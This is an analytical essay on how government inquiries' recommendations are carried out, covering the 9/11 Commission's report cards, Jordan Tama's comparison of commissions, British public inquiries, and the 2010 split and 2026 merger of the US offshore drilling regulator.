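The commission closed on August 21, 2004, so it no longer existed while Congress was negotiating. Its members carried on as a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. Kean and Hamilton ran it with a tiny staff from a Washington office, according to Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006). The project used private funds, held public sessions on unfinished recommendations and sent members to testify before Congress. It had no subpoena power and no right to see classified documents.

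On December 5, 2005, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005) graded the government on all 41 recommendations. It gave one A-minus, for action against terrorist financing. Counting pluses and minuses with their letter, the other grades were 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds, five Fs and two incompletes. The report also identified legislation that would raise two of the Fs. The grade for distributing security grants according to risk would become an A if Congress enacted a House provision, and the grade for giving emergency workers more radio spectrum would become a C if a pending bill passed.

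The new intelligence director and the counterterrorism center each received a B, while both grades for information sharing were Ds. Congress had created the offices in a few months, but the agencies still had little reason to share what they knew. Kean and Hamilton said that the changes in the 2004 act were structural and could not correct the problems by themselves, according to EHS Today's *U.S. Preparedness Receives Poor Grades from Members of 9/11 Commission* (2005).

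Falkenrath thought the report card was shallow. He pointed out that the former commissioners no longer had inside access to the FBI, yet gave it a C for building a national security workforce. He doubted that a D could sum up diplomacy with Saudi Arabia, and asked whether the grades measured progress or just compliance with the commission. PBS News Hour (2005) reported that Dan Bartlett, a presidential counselor, said the administration had acted on around 70 of the commission's recommendations. The commissioners listed 41.

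The project closed at the end of 2005, but Democrats took up its list of unfinished recommendations and promised during the 2006 congressional campaign to enact them. After winning both chambers, they made the legislation the first bill of the new House. Bush signed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act on August 3, 2007.

The act dealt with several of the poor grades. Congress tied more of the security grants to risk, though each state kept a guaranteed minimum, and required the government to publish the total intelligence budget every year unless the president waived the requirement for national security reasons. It also rebuilt the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which in 2005 had no office, no staff and no confirmed members, as an independent agency, but the new board did not have enough members to operate until 2012. Congress went beyond the commission's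 recommendations by requiring every US-bound shipping container to be scanned abroad by 2012, a requirement the Department of Homeland Security never met.

### How many recommendations took effect

The clearest overall count is the *Tenth Anniversary Report Card* of August 2011, by Kean and Hamilton's group at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. It found nine of the 41 recommendations unfinished. Three of the nine were unfulfilled and six needed improvement, according to Defense Daily. The former commissioner John Lehman described the other 32, or 78%, as implemented "to some degree", The Washington Times (2011) reported. The 78% therefore includes partial successes, and the people counting had written the recommendations.

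By this measure the government had ignored 7% of the recommendations and clearly fallen short on another 15%. The recommendation on radio spectrum was among those still unfinished, because legislators disagreed about whether to give a block of spectrum to emergency services or auction it to a commercial company. Congress gave the block to emergency services in 2012, more than ten years after the attacks.

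The House intelligence committee's August 2026 review covers fewer recommendations but gives more detail on what happened to them. The table lists its findings next to the 2005 grades.

| Recommendation | Grade, December 2005 | Status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single intelligence director | B | Adopted; authority over budgets still limited |
| National Counterterrorism Center | B | Adopted, with a reduced operational role |
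| Information sharing | D for incentives, D for government-wide sharing | Much improved, still in progress |
| Publishing the intelligence budget | F | Adopted in 2007 |
| Biometric checks on travelers entering and leaving | B | In progress; exit checks incomplete |
| Reform of congressional intelligence oversight | D | Partly adopted |
| Moving CIA paramilitary operations to the Pentagon | No separate grade | Not adopted |

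### Why Congress did not reform itself

The commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". One problem was that the intelligence committees authorized programs, but the appropriations committees funded them, mainly through their defense subcommittees. An agency that disliked an instruction from an intelligence committee could appeal to the appropriators. The commission proposed either a joint House and Senate intelligence committee or a single committee in each chamber with power over both policy and funding.

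The Senate made limited changes in October 2004. It ended the eight-year limit on serving on its intelligence committee and provided for an appropriations subcommittee on intelligence, which it has never set up. In 2007 the House created a panel of up to 13 members, three of them from its intelligence committee, to study intelligence spending. The panel could only advise, because the defense appropriations subcommittee kept its authority over the appropriations bill. The House disbanded the panel four years later.

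Oversight of homeland security changed even less. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, by the commission's count. Both chambers set up homeland security committees, but other committees kept much of their jurisdiction. When the former commissioners met again ten years later, they described oversight reform as their only major recommendation that nobody had acted on, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *9/11 Commission members warn of emerging threats in new report* (2014).

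Each chamber can rewrite its committee rules without the president or the other chamber, but the members who would have had to approve the change would have lost by it. A seat on a committee with money to distribute helps a legislator raise funds and serve constituents. The commission had predicted the difficulty, writing that "Few things are more difficult to change in Washington" than committee jurisdiction. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argued similarly in her 2011 book *Eyes on Spies* that overseeing secret agencies wins few votes and that legislators protect their territory even when that weakens oversight.

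The House intelligence committee still wants policy and funding decisions to be more closely connected. Its support is unsurprising because it would gain power from the change, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

### How much credit the commission deserves

Much of the government's response to September 11 came before the commission had done any work. By the end of 2002 Congress had expanded surveillance powers, put airport screening under federal control, tightened border checks and voted to create the Department of Homeland Security. The department opened in March 2003 with 22 existing agencies and offices (Department of Homeland Security, 2011). The National Counterterrorism Center absorbed the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, which the administration had set up the year before the commission's report. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, was already changing the bureau's priorities,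 and the commission largely endorsed his changes. An attack that killed nearly 3,000 people would have led to major laws even without a commission.

The intelligence director is a better test of the commission's influence. In December 2002 the joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees also recommended creating a powerful director, in response to the same attack. Congress did nothing about it for a year and a half, then acted within five months of the commission's report. This timing makes it hard to argue that the attack alone produced the 2004 act. Falkenrath called the new position a direct consequence of the commission's work.

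Other things had also changed by the summer of 2004, however. American forces had failed to find the weapons of mass destruction that US intelligence agencies had said Iraq had, and a Senate committee published a damning report on the faulty intelligence two weeks before the commission's report. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, had just left office, and both presidential candidates wanted to look serious about terrorism. The commission probably deserves most of the credit for the design that Congress considered and a good share of the credit for the timing. In a year without an election, the same proposals might have stalled in the Armed Services committees.

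### Whether the reforms improved intelligence

The United States has not suffered another attack on the scale of September 11. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, called this a "towering achievement" before the House intelligence committee in May 2026 and gave the commission's recommendations much of the credit. But Hoffman's *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* warns against treating this record as proof that the system is infallible. The committee acknowledged that luck, alert citizens and foreign police had helped to stop plots. Attacks of that size were also rare before 2001, so their absence since then is weak evidence of which reform worked.

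The attempted bombing of an airliner over Detroit in December 2009 showed that getting information to the new National Counterterrorism Center did not ensure that anyone there would put it together. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded with an explosive device that failed to detonate. Analysts at both the center and the CIA had access to information about him beforehand, but the Obama administration found that staff responsible for terrorist watchlists had not searched all the available databases.

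The committee defends the center by arguing that successful operations often stay secret while failures make news. It adds that many later attackers were Americans acting alone, whom a center focused on foreign terrorism would have had trouble finding. Both points are reasonable, but they make the center's performance very hard for outsiders to judge.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought the reorganization was a mistake. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he argued that governments will always miss some surprise attacks, because signs that look obvious afterward are mixed with countless false ones beforehand, and that the commission's history of the plot therefore did not show that organizing the agencies differently would have stopped it. Falkenrath, who admired the history, also found the recommendations only loosely connected to it. Posner feared that a central director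 would add a layer of bureaucracy and weaken the competition through which agencies catch one another's mistakes. He blamed the rush to legislate partly on the election and the drive for unanimity. He would have preferred a domestic intelligence agency separate from the FBI, which the commission had considered and rejected.

Zegart objected for nearly the opposite reason. In *Spying Blind* (2007) she attributed the failure to agencies that had not adapted after the Cold War because their cultures, career incentives and structures made change difficult. She faulted the 2004 act for leaving most of these obstacles in place and creating a director too weak to overcome them. The Detroit case fits her account of habits surviving a reorganization, but it also supports Posner's doubt that better coordination can reliably produce a warning.

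The record of the director's office since then partly supports both of them. In 2011 Kean and Hamilton found that the director was still not the driving force they had wanted and that the position's authority over budgets and personnel remained "lamentably ambiguous". The office's designers had expected a staff of a few hundred, but it grew to between 1,800 and 2,000. In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut the staff by nearly half, as MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as 'Board of Directors' Over Intel Community* recounts. She also folded most of the center on weapons proliferation into other parts of the office. Congress had created that center in the 2004 act at the commission's suggestion.

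President Trump called the office "unnecessary and/or too big" in June 2026, according to Fox News' *Trump moves to slash intelligence office ahead of permanent chief's arrival*, and an acting director removed about 50 more people that month. Abolishing the office would take an act of Congress, but the acting director could cut staff without one. By November, the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the departed staff to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

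## Why some commission recommendations are carried out and others are not

Congress enacted much of what the 9/11 Commission recommended, but one success can't show which features of a commission matter, so researchers have compared many commissions. Their conclusions depend partly on how they define success, because a recommendation can get through one stage and fail at the next.

### Acceptance, enactment and effect

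A government accepts a recommendation when it announces that it agrees, and enacts it by changing a law, a rule or a budget. It still has to get officials to act on the change. Congress, for example, passed a law requiring the scanning of every US-bound shipping container, but the Department of Homeland Security never carried it out. Even when officials do act, a recommendation achieves its purpose only if the harm it was meant to prevent becomes less likely.

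British inquiries have sometimes had to repeat the recommendations of earlier ones. A 1988 inquiry into a fatal fire at King's Cross underground station in London recommended better radio communication between transport and emergency workers. The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* reports that this had still not been done by July 7, 2005, when bombers attacked the London transport network. The inquest into those bombings identified further failings. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, complained that the authorities had not adequately addressed those failings and that they had happened again in Manchester. The Shipman inquiry called for reform of how doctors certify deaths, and a later inquiry into failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust had to call for it again.

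### Tama's comparison of 51 commissions

The most systematic comparison is political scientist Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011). Tama counted an advisory body as a commission if Congress or the executive branch had set it up for a limited time and it had to report within four years. It also needed at least two members, and they couldn't all be government officials. He excluded the commissions on closing military bases because the president and Congress must accept or reject their lists whole, which gives the commissions more than advisory power. His statistical chapter, *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, covers all 51 national security panels that reported between 1981 and 2006, so the sample isn't limited to memorable ones.

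Tama measured the impact of commissions by checking whether the government adopted their main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95, and scores ranged from 1.33 for a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces to 4.61 for the 9/11 Commission.

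Tama found that commissions had more impact when they followed a disaster or government scandal, when the executive branch rather than Congress had created them, and when they had a narrow mandate. Presidents can appoint members faster than Congress can, and those members are usually less divided politically, so they can agree and report before interest fades. He also concluded that most commissions owe their influence more to political credibility than to expertise. After a disaster, politicians often want to act but can't agree on what to do. A proposal unanimously supported by respected figures from both parties gives them something to agree on, which Tama calls a focal point.

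Tama's best evidence that a commission can cause reform is the Robb-Silberman Commission. President Bush appointed it in February 2004 to investigate the faulty intelligence on Iraqi weapons, mainly to relieve political pressure before the election. It reported in March 2005 with 74 proposals. Bush ordered agency heads to explain how they would implement each one, and his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, met them repeatedly to press for action. Within a year the FBI had a new national security branch and the Justice Department a new national security division. The FBI had opposed its reorganization, but a senior FBI official told Tama that it happened because the commission had prompted Bush to insist. This testimony is fairly persuasive because the official had no obvious reason to flatter the commission.

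Other scholars questioned the measurements in a published exchange with Tama, Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*. Loch Johnson, one of these scholars, pointed out that the impact scores rested on a median of six interviews per commission, and in some cases as few as two. A 2000 commission on terrorism under Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although in Johnson's view it had led to many quiet improvements inside the agencies. Johnson had worked for Aspin-Brown, so he was not a neutral judge, but the Bremer score is odd regardless. Tama replied that officials would have taken quiet changes into account in their ratings.

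Tama counted adoption as success even if the reform later failed, reasoning that commissions have usually disbanded by the time agencies carry out the proposals. Amy Zegart checked whether agencies had implemented proposals and found that intelligence commissions achieved very little in the decade before September 11. Tama attributed the difference between their findings partly to her stricter standard and partly to the period she studied, when most commissions were not prompted by a crisis. An older study by Thomas Wolanin found that the government had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of 99 commissions.

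### Whether successful commissions had easier tasks

Governments don't assign tasks to commissions at random, so a feature such as a narrow mandate can look useful only because commissions with easy tasks tend to have it. Suppose governments adopt the proposals of 80% of commissions with easy tasks and 20% of those with hard ones, regardless of mandate. Suppose also that 15 of 20 easy tasks go to commissions with narrow mandates, but only five of 20 hard tasks do. Governments will then adopt the proposals of 13 of the 20 narrow commissions and seven of the 20 broad ones, even though the mandate makes no difference. Tama controlled for several other variables, but there is no good measure of how hard a reform is, and 51 cases are too few to separate the effects of many variables.

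This objection least weakens the case that a crisis matters. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. Bush and Cheney declined a briefing on it. Tama (2011) reports in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that after September 11, Senator Lieberman called the commission's chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal, which led to the Department of Homeland Security. The commission's members, mandate and report were the same before and after the attacks, so none of them can explain the change in response. It is less clear how much the commission contributed. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without it, but Congress might well have found another reorganization plan after an attack of that size.

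The advantage of executive commissions is harder to interpret, because presidents and cabinet secretaries sometimes create a commission to support what they already want. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, sponsored the commission on the 1983 bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut to advance reforms he favored. Tama's later article *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* describes commissions as a useful way for presidents to assert power over agencies. Such a commission may help a president win an argument inside the government, but the high rate at which its recommendations are adopted would partly reflect his prior support for them.

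Two commissions that followed the 1998 bombings of US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania seem to offer a closer comparison. The executive branch's panel, under Admiral William Crowe, led to more money for embassy security, while the congressional commission, under Bremer, was unsuccessful. But Crowe's panel dealt with embassy security and Bremer's with terrorism policy as a whole, so the different results could be due to who appointed each commission, what it was asked to do, or both.

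A commission with a small task has fewer interests to satisfy and finishes sooner, and its proposals are easier to adopt. A government could therefore improve its record of adopting recommendations by narrowing its commissions' mandates, but end up with less reform. Congress gave the 9/11 Commission a broad mandate, and it took about 20 months, yet it scored highest of all. Its timing before an election probably mattered more than its speed.

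Unanimity can't be enough for success, since more than two-thirds of Tama's panels achieved it. It may also reflect an easy subject, or members dropping whatever they couldn't agree on. But members have some control over it. Slade Gorton, a Republican on the 9/11 Commission, said he and others chose not to write minority opinions that would weaken the report. Congress's earlier joint inquiry into the same attack published harsh dissents and won little public support for its proposals. This contrast is better evidence that unanimity helps than the overall figures are, although the joint inquiry also lacked the commission's public campaign.

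A 2010 commission on the federal debt shows how hard it is to identify one cause of failure. Only 11 of its 18 members supported its final proposals, and neither President Obama nor Congress adopted them. Twelve members were serving in Congress and under pressure from their parties, there was no immediate crisis, and the proposals would have raised taxes and cut spending. Any of these factors could explain both the split among members and the failure of the proposals.

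How hard commissioners lobby after the report also depends partly on circumstances, because they have more reason to campaign when they think they can win. Harold Brown, who had led the Aspin-Brown Commission, admitted to Tama that its members had not made "a big push". The commission had no crisis to exploit, so a bigger push might have achieved little. Tama found no clear evidence that shorter lists of recommendations do better, but he noticed that journalists and legislators seldom discuss more than a handful, and he advised commissions to choose that handful themselves.

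### The Deepwater Horizon commission

By most of these criteria, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill should have done well. Obama created it by executive order a month after the blowout, and it had a single disaster to explain. Its seven members agreed on a report in January 2011, less than eight months after the commission was created. Like the 9/11 commissioners, they then formed a private group, Oil Spill Commission Action, which published report cards.

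| Who had to act | Main recommendations | Grade, April 2012 | Grade, April 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Separate safety regulation from leasing; make operators analyze and manage the risks of each well; improve planning for spills | B | B |
| Congress | Raise the limit on liability; secure the regulator's funding; send 80% of the spill's Clean Water Act penalties to Gulf restoration | D | D+ |
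| Industry | Create a safety institute; be ready to contain a runaway well | C+ | B− |

The RESTORE Act, which Congress passed between the two report cards, dealt with the penalties but left the liability limit alone.

The commission's lack of subpoena power probably doesn't explain Congress's low grades. It made conflicting accounts of what happened on the rig harder to resolve, but the case for a higher liability limit or a better-funded regulator didn't depend on those details.

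The commission's political standing is a more likely explanation. Obama chose all seven members, whereas leaders of both parties had chosen most of the 9/11 commissioners. Some Republicans complained that the panel had too little experience of drilling and too many members who were hostile to it. Republicans won control of the House two months before the report came out. The proposals would also have imposed costs on a powerful industry. Tama had argued that security reforms are easier to pass because they seldom directly affect most people's standard of living, and drilling rules lack that advantage.

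The grades also reflect how hard each task was. The Interior Department could act alone, while a new liability law needed a House majority, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The administration received a B even though it adopted some recommendations only in part. Interior separated the safety agency from leasing but did not give the agency's head a fixed term, which the commission had wanted as protection from political pressure.

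### Recommendations that are hard to carry out

Political scientists usually say that recommendations fail because powerful ministers, officials or industries dislike them and work to undermine them. *Left on the shelf* (Stark, 2020) tested this explanation on inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and identified three other explanations.

A recommendation can fail because an inquiry underestimates how hard it is to adopt a policy from elsewhere, which scholars call policy transfer. An emergency service, for instance, may lack the staff or legal powers that made another service's system work. In other cases, officials sort the recommendations and refer some to existing processes for refining policy, where working groups and consultations can change or stall them. Other recommendations reach what Stark calls the "street level", the police officers, nurses or local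 officials who would have to carry them out, before anyone has checked whether these workers have the capacity.

On this account, many recommendations fail without anyone trying to block them. That would call for a different remedy, because pressing ministers would achieve little if a local fire service could not do what the inquiry asked. However, the explanations can overlap, since a minister who dislikes a proposal can send it to a working group, or accept it and provide no money. To judge how much Stark's three factors matter, one would also need to know how often they affect recommendations that governments do carry out.

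British inquiries may also have unusually difficult tasks, because campaigners often seek one as a last resort. The Institute for Government (2025) observed that the inquiries into infected blood and into the Post Office, which had prosecuted its own branch managers on the evidence of faulty software, each followed several investigations that had failed to identify the underlying problem. A low rate of implementation after such inquiries could be due more to the difficulty of the problems than to how the inquiries worked.

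### Who keeps track in Britain

The share of inquiry recommendations that Britain implements is unknown, because no one is required to record it. The Solicitors Journal has noted that the Inquiries Act 2005 doesn't require the government to respond to recommendations, explain why it rejects any, or even acknowledge an inquiry's findings. In 2018 the National Audit Office found that no organization in government or Parliament was responsible for monitoring whether departments had implemented recommendations. Parliamentary committees may monitor this but don't have to, and the Institute for Government found in 2017 that they had fully examined the results of only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990, according to IFSEC Global.

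The inquiry into the abuse of detainees at Brook House, an immigration detention center near Gatwick Airport, made 33 recommendations. A year after it ended, its chair, Kate Eves, said the government had implemented one. *Public inquiries* (Williams, 2026), a paper for the Nuffield Foundation, cites a BBC report that it was impossible to be sure whether ministers had accepted another 23, and that there was no information about a further five. A legal challenge over the government's alleged failure to implement the recommendations was unsuccessful.

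A good reason not to make recommendations binding is that an inquiry's chair is unelected and doesn't have to find the money, while ministers answer to Parliament for what they spend and whom they regulate. Ministers could still be required to explain their decisions. *When Things Go Wrong*, published in 2020 by the law reform charity JUSTICE, complained that ministers had no routine procedure for explaining why they had rejected a recommendation or for accounting for promises to carry one out.

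In September 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that inquiries too often failed, "chiefly because when they report there is no obligation on government to act", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*. The committee proposed that a joint committee of both houses monitor what departments did in response.

The government's response in 2025 accepted many of the smaller proposals. The Cabinet Office has a permanent Inquiries Unit, which shares experience between inquiry teams and offers chairs help in writing recommendations that departments can carry out. That help could prevent some of the practical failures Stark described, although a chair who relies on officials to judge what is feasible may ask for less. The government has also set up an online dashboard of its progress on some recent inquiries, and promised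 to publish its guidance on inquiries "in due course".

The dashboard makes it easier to see which recommendations ministers have accepted, but it can't show that anything has changed if departments assess their own work. Auditors at the Northern Ireland Audit Office have instead used their right of access to departments to ask for evidence that officials had implemented inquiry recommendations. Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change* reports that one of their biggest difficulties was getting past departments "marking their own homework".

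Campaigners want an independent body to follow up recommendations throughout the United Kingdom. INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, has proposed one called the National Oversight Mechanism. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee on public administration was considering whether to take on a similar role, as the infected blood inquiry had suggested. A bill known as the Hillsborough Law, still before Parliament that month, would require officials to be candid with inquiries and make some failures a crime. Williams doubted that it would achieve much in practice. The bill's main duties concern the evidence an inquiry receives, not what happens to its recommendations.

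Williams proposed a permanent Council of Inquiries made up of independent bodies that already collect complaints and evidence of harm, such as ombudsmen and the chief coroner. The council would advise Parliament on when to order an inquiry that ministers had refused, then review whether the government had carried out the recommendations. Williams acknowledged that a governing party with a majority might steer Parliament away from politically sensitive inquiries. The same majority could protect a minister whom the council criticized for ignoring a recommendation, but the minister would at least have to defend the decision in public.

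## Splitting and remerging the US offshore drilling regulator

The Interior Department split its offshore regulator into three parts after the Deepwater Horizon blowout and recombined two of them in 2026, both times without waiting for Congress to legislate.

### What a reorganization can change

A reorganization can change a regulator's mission, legal powers, budget, staff, reporting line and name. The mission is what the staff should achieve, such as preventing accidents or raising revenue. Legal powers are the orders and penalties the regulator can impose on companies. The reporting line runs from the regulator's head to their supervisor.

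In the United States, a cabinet secretary can usually rename an agency, redefine its mission and choose its supervisor, as long as the agency stays inside the department and someone carries out the duties Congress has assigned. Only Congress can grant powers that existing statutes don't allow. Its appropriations also limit how many people an agency can hire. Because one secretary can reverse another's order, only Congress can make a new mission or reporting line last. Japan's legislature protected its nuclear regulator's mission and reporting line in this way after Fukushima.

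| Feature | Who can normally change it | Division of 2010–11 | Merger of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | The secretary, within statutory duties | Leasing, safety and revenue separated | Leasing and safety together; revenue still separate |
| Legal powers | Congress | No change | No change |
| Budget | Congress | More money for inspectors | Administration seeking cuts |
| Staff | The secretary, within the budget | More inspectors and engineers | About a third fewer people than under Biden |
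| Reporting line | The secretary inside the department; Congress beyond it | Revenue office under a different assistant secretary | One director for leasing and safety instead of two |
| Name | The secretary | Three new names | One new name for the merged bureaus |

### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, after congressional hearings on inefficiency in offshore operations. MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced the safety rules. These duties can conflict, because an inspector who shuts down a well also cuts off its royalties.

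In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that MMS employees had taken gifts, directed contracts to favored clients, and used drugs and had sex with people who worked for energy companies, according to the Associated Press. These employees worked on the revenue side of the agency. In May 2010 the inspector general reported that safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts such as tickets to sporting events from an offshore company.

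After the blowout, environmental staff told an Interior Department safety board that managers had changed or played down findings of possible environmental harm to speed up drilling. The board concluded in September 2010 that promoting oil and gas might have come at the expense of protecting the environment, according to *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

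Interior had already renamed MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement in June 2010, though the new name alone did not change anyone's duties. That October the department moved revenue collection to a separate Office of Natural Resources Revenue. On October 1, 2011, it divided the rest in two. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over drilling permits, inspections and safety rules. Both bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary, so the conflict between promoting drilling and policing it remained at that level.

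### What reviewers found after the division

According to BSEE's *Reforms*, the number of inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico rose from 55 in April 2010 to 92 in 2016, and the number of engineers from 106 in 2011 to 129. Congress made much of this increase possible by supplying money that could have paid for more inspectors at MMS too.

GAO found in a 2016 audit that, more than five years after the blowout, BSEE was still investigating accidents under manuals from 2003 to 2010. Investigators had criticized this guidance in 2010 because it had no detailed requirements for planning an investigation, documenting evidence or checking the quality of the work. BSEE had signed a contract worth about $560,000 for an electronic case system in 2014 but was not using it, so its special investigators kept paper files. They had taken part in five panel investigations since August 2013, and all five took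 longer than the eight-month target. BSEE reserves these in-depth investigations for deaths, blowouts and other serious accidents.

BSEE could issue warnings, shut down equipment and impose fines of up to $40,000 a day per violation, but it had no written criteria for choosing among these penalties. Officials told GAO that similar violations could therefore bring different penalties, even within one region. In 2012 BSEE announced plans for a regulation to strengthen its enforcement powers, but it dropped the plans a year later because it considered other rules more urgent.

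BSEE did worse on environmental checks. In fiscal year 2014, its Gulf office aimed to check all the environmental documents companies submitted but checked less than a third. It also aimed to inspect 10% of facilities for environmental compliance but inspected less than 1%. Eight of its 22 funded environmental posts were empty because the deputy director had not authorized hiring. By the end of fiscal 2015, BSEE had accumulated $7.1 million in unspent money for this work.

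Federal law requires Interior to inspect every offshore facility at least once a year, and inspectors work partly from a checklist. In 2012 BSEE began developing extra inspections for the riskiest facilities, but it halted a trial in 2016 because the risk model was of doubtful use and the instructions were unclear. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017), regional staff with long experience of such inspections could have caught these faults earlier, but headquarters had made little use of their advice. In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of high-risk government programs.

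BSEE had meanwhile paid about $450,000 for a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments. The review, *Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement*, appeared in March 2017, the same month as GAO's second report, and was much more favorable. The Academy concluded that creating BSEE had "significantly strengthened the federal government's ability to effectively oversee industry", according to FEDweek's *Interior Department Bureau Gets Good Review*. Petroleum News reported that the Academy wanted BSEE to remain separate but warned that BSEE and BOEM still depended on each other and needed a better way to settle disagreements.

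The two assessments are less contradictory than they sound because the nonprofit looked at the new bureau's progress over five years, while GAO looked at whether it had finished particular tasks. BSEE had chosen and paid the nonprofit, which is a reason to give GAO's account more weight on the details. Neither assessment shows whether accidents became less likely.

BSEE eventually carried out all nine of GAO's 2016 recommendations. GAO recorded new investigation and enforcement procedures in 2017 and 2018, five more environmental posts in 2020, and a new system for classifying investigations in October 2021, ten years after BSEE opened.

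The National Academies reported in 2023 that BSEE had begun risk-based inspections, but it chose its targets mainly from earlier inspection results rather than the data models reviewers had proposed. They credited the reorganization with giving BSEE "a clear and focused safety mission". They also wrote that nobody had presented compelling evidence that BSEE or MMS had acted inappropriately in overseeing the industry. That conclusion seems too generous to MMS, given the gifts in Lake Charles and what the environmental staff told the safety board.

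### Inherited problems and new ones

Many of BSEE's faults predated it. Its investigation manuals were older than the bureau, and in 2010 reviewers had told its predecessor to work out how to use its penalties. Dividing MMS did not cause these problems, but it left them unfixed because someone still had to write new procedures.

Reorganizing caused other problems. In June 2010 Interior set up a special investigations unit. Under the unit's rules, its chief chose the members of accident panels, but older manuals still in force gave that choice to the regional director. Managers then disagreed about whether engineers or investigators should run the panels. Many of the unit's investigators came from law enforcement, and an internal review warned that companies might consult lawyers before answering questions.

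BSEE began another internal restructuring in October 2013, which delayed other work. In January 2015 it ended a contract to develop performance measures because it wanted to finish restructuring first. The same month, the inspector general suspended an evaluation of its accident investigations for a similar reason. In February the deputy director put regional environmental staff back under their regional directors. This reversed a 2011 reform that had them report to headquarters so that environmental concerns would carry more weight. The head of the environmental division told GAO he did not know why the reform had been reversed.

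The loss of a board that was supposed to look for patterns in accidents is harder to classify. MMS created the board in 2009, and it stopped operating after the blowout. BSEE's managers thought filing the accident reports was enough, and in 2016 the bureau's policy still assigned the analysis to the defunct board. But the board had never produced a report, so the reorganization may not have done much harm here.

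BSEE had the money and authority to fill its empty environmental posts, but its managers chose not to. The vacancies were neither inherited nor caused by the reorganization.

### The merger of 2026

The first Trump administration considered recombining the two bureaus, BOEM and BSEE, in 2017. Ocean Conservancy's *No to This Merger* (2017) argued against it. So did Michael Bromwich, who had carried out the 2011 division, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2017). The bureaus stayed separate, and in 2023 Interior moved oversight of offshore wind safety from BOEM to BSEE, a change the 2017 nonprofit review had recommended.

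On April 3, 2026, Interior announced that it would merge BOEM and BSEE into a Marine Minerals Administration. According to Mondaq, President Trump's budget request, released the same day, also proposed the merger. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order on July 10, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026).

Burgum did not need a new statute to merge the bureaus. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act makes the secretary responsible for inspecting platforms and investigating accidents, and does not require a separate bureau to do it. He also cited sections 2 and 5 of the 1950 reorganization plan, which Salazar had relied on in 2010. Section 2 lets the secretary delegate duties within the department, and section 5 lets him move the staff, records and money that go with them. The stalled CLEAR Act of 2010 would have written separate leasing,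 safety and revenue agencies into law. If it had been enacted, Burgum would have had to ask Congress to merge them.

In the order, the Interior Department argued that having two bureaus duplicated executives, computer systems and support staff, and slowed decisions that both had to make. Their regional offices were already in the same three cities. In Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, said that two agencies administering the same statute could cause inconsistencies and delays. This is plausible, since the 2017 reviewers had also noticed disagreements between the bureaus. However, Burgum's order contains no estimate of the savings.

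Interior also argued that the main causes of the blowout were company failures, not the way MMS was organized, and that the stronger safety rules adopted since then would remain. Companies did make the decisive mistakes on the rig, but a safety regulator's job is to catch such mistakes, so the companies' fault does not show that MMS was well organized to catch them.

Critics saw the plan as a return to the old conflict of duties. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, called it a handout to the oil industry. Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Jared Huffman, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee Interior, feared that the department was "collapsing the firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety. *Ranking Members Heinrich and Huffman Lead Call for Investigation*, their press release on EIN Presswire, says Congress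 established independent oversight after the blowout, but Interior did so by its own order and could therefore end it.

The merger only partly restores MMS, because revenue collection remains separate. But a single director now has to both expand leasing and decide how strictly to police it. Disagreements between BOEM and BSEE could previously go to the assistant secretary, but the new director can settle them inside the agency, where outsiders are less likely to hear of them.

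How much protection the old arrangement gave is debatable. BSEE relaxed its well control rule in 2019, while it was a separate bureau. The Department of the Interior promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" in its *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, yet within a month of the merger it proposed to loosen its Arctic drilling rule. It described the proposal as consistent with Burgum's order. The administration might well have proposed the same change if the two bureaus had stayed separate.

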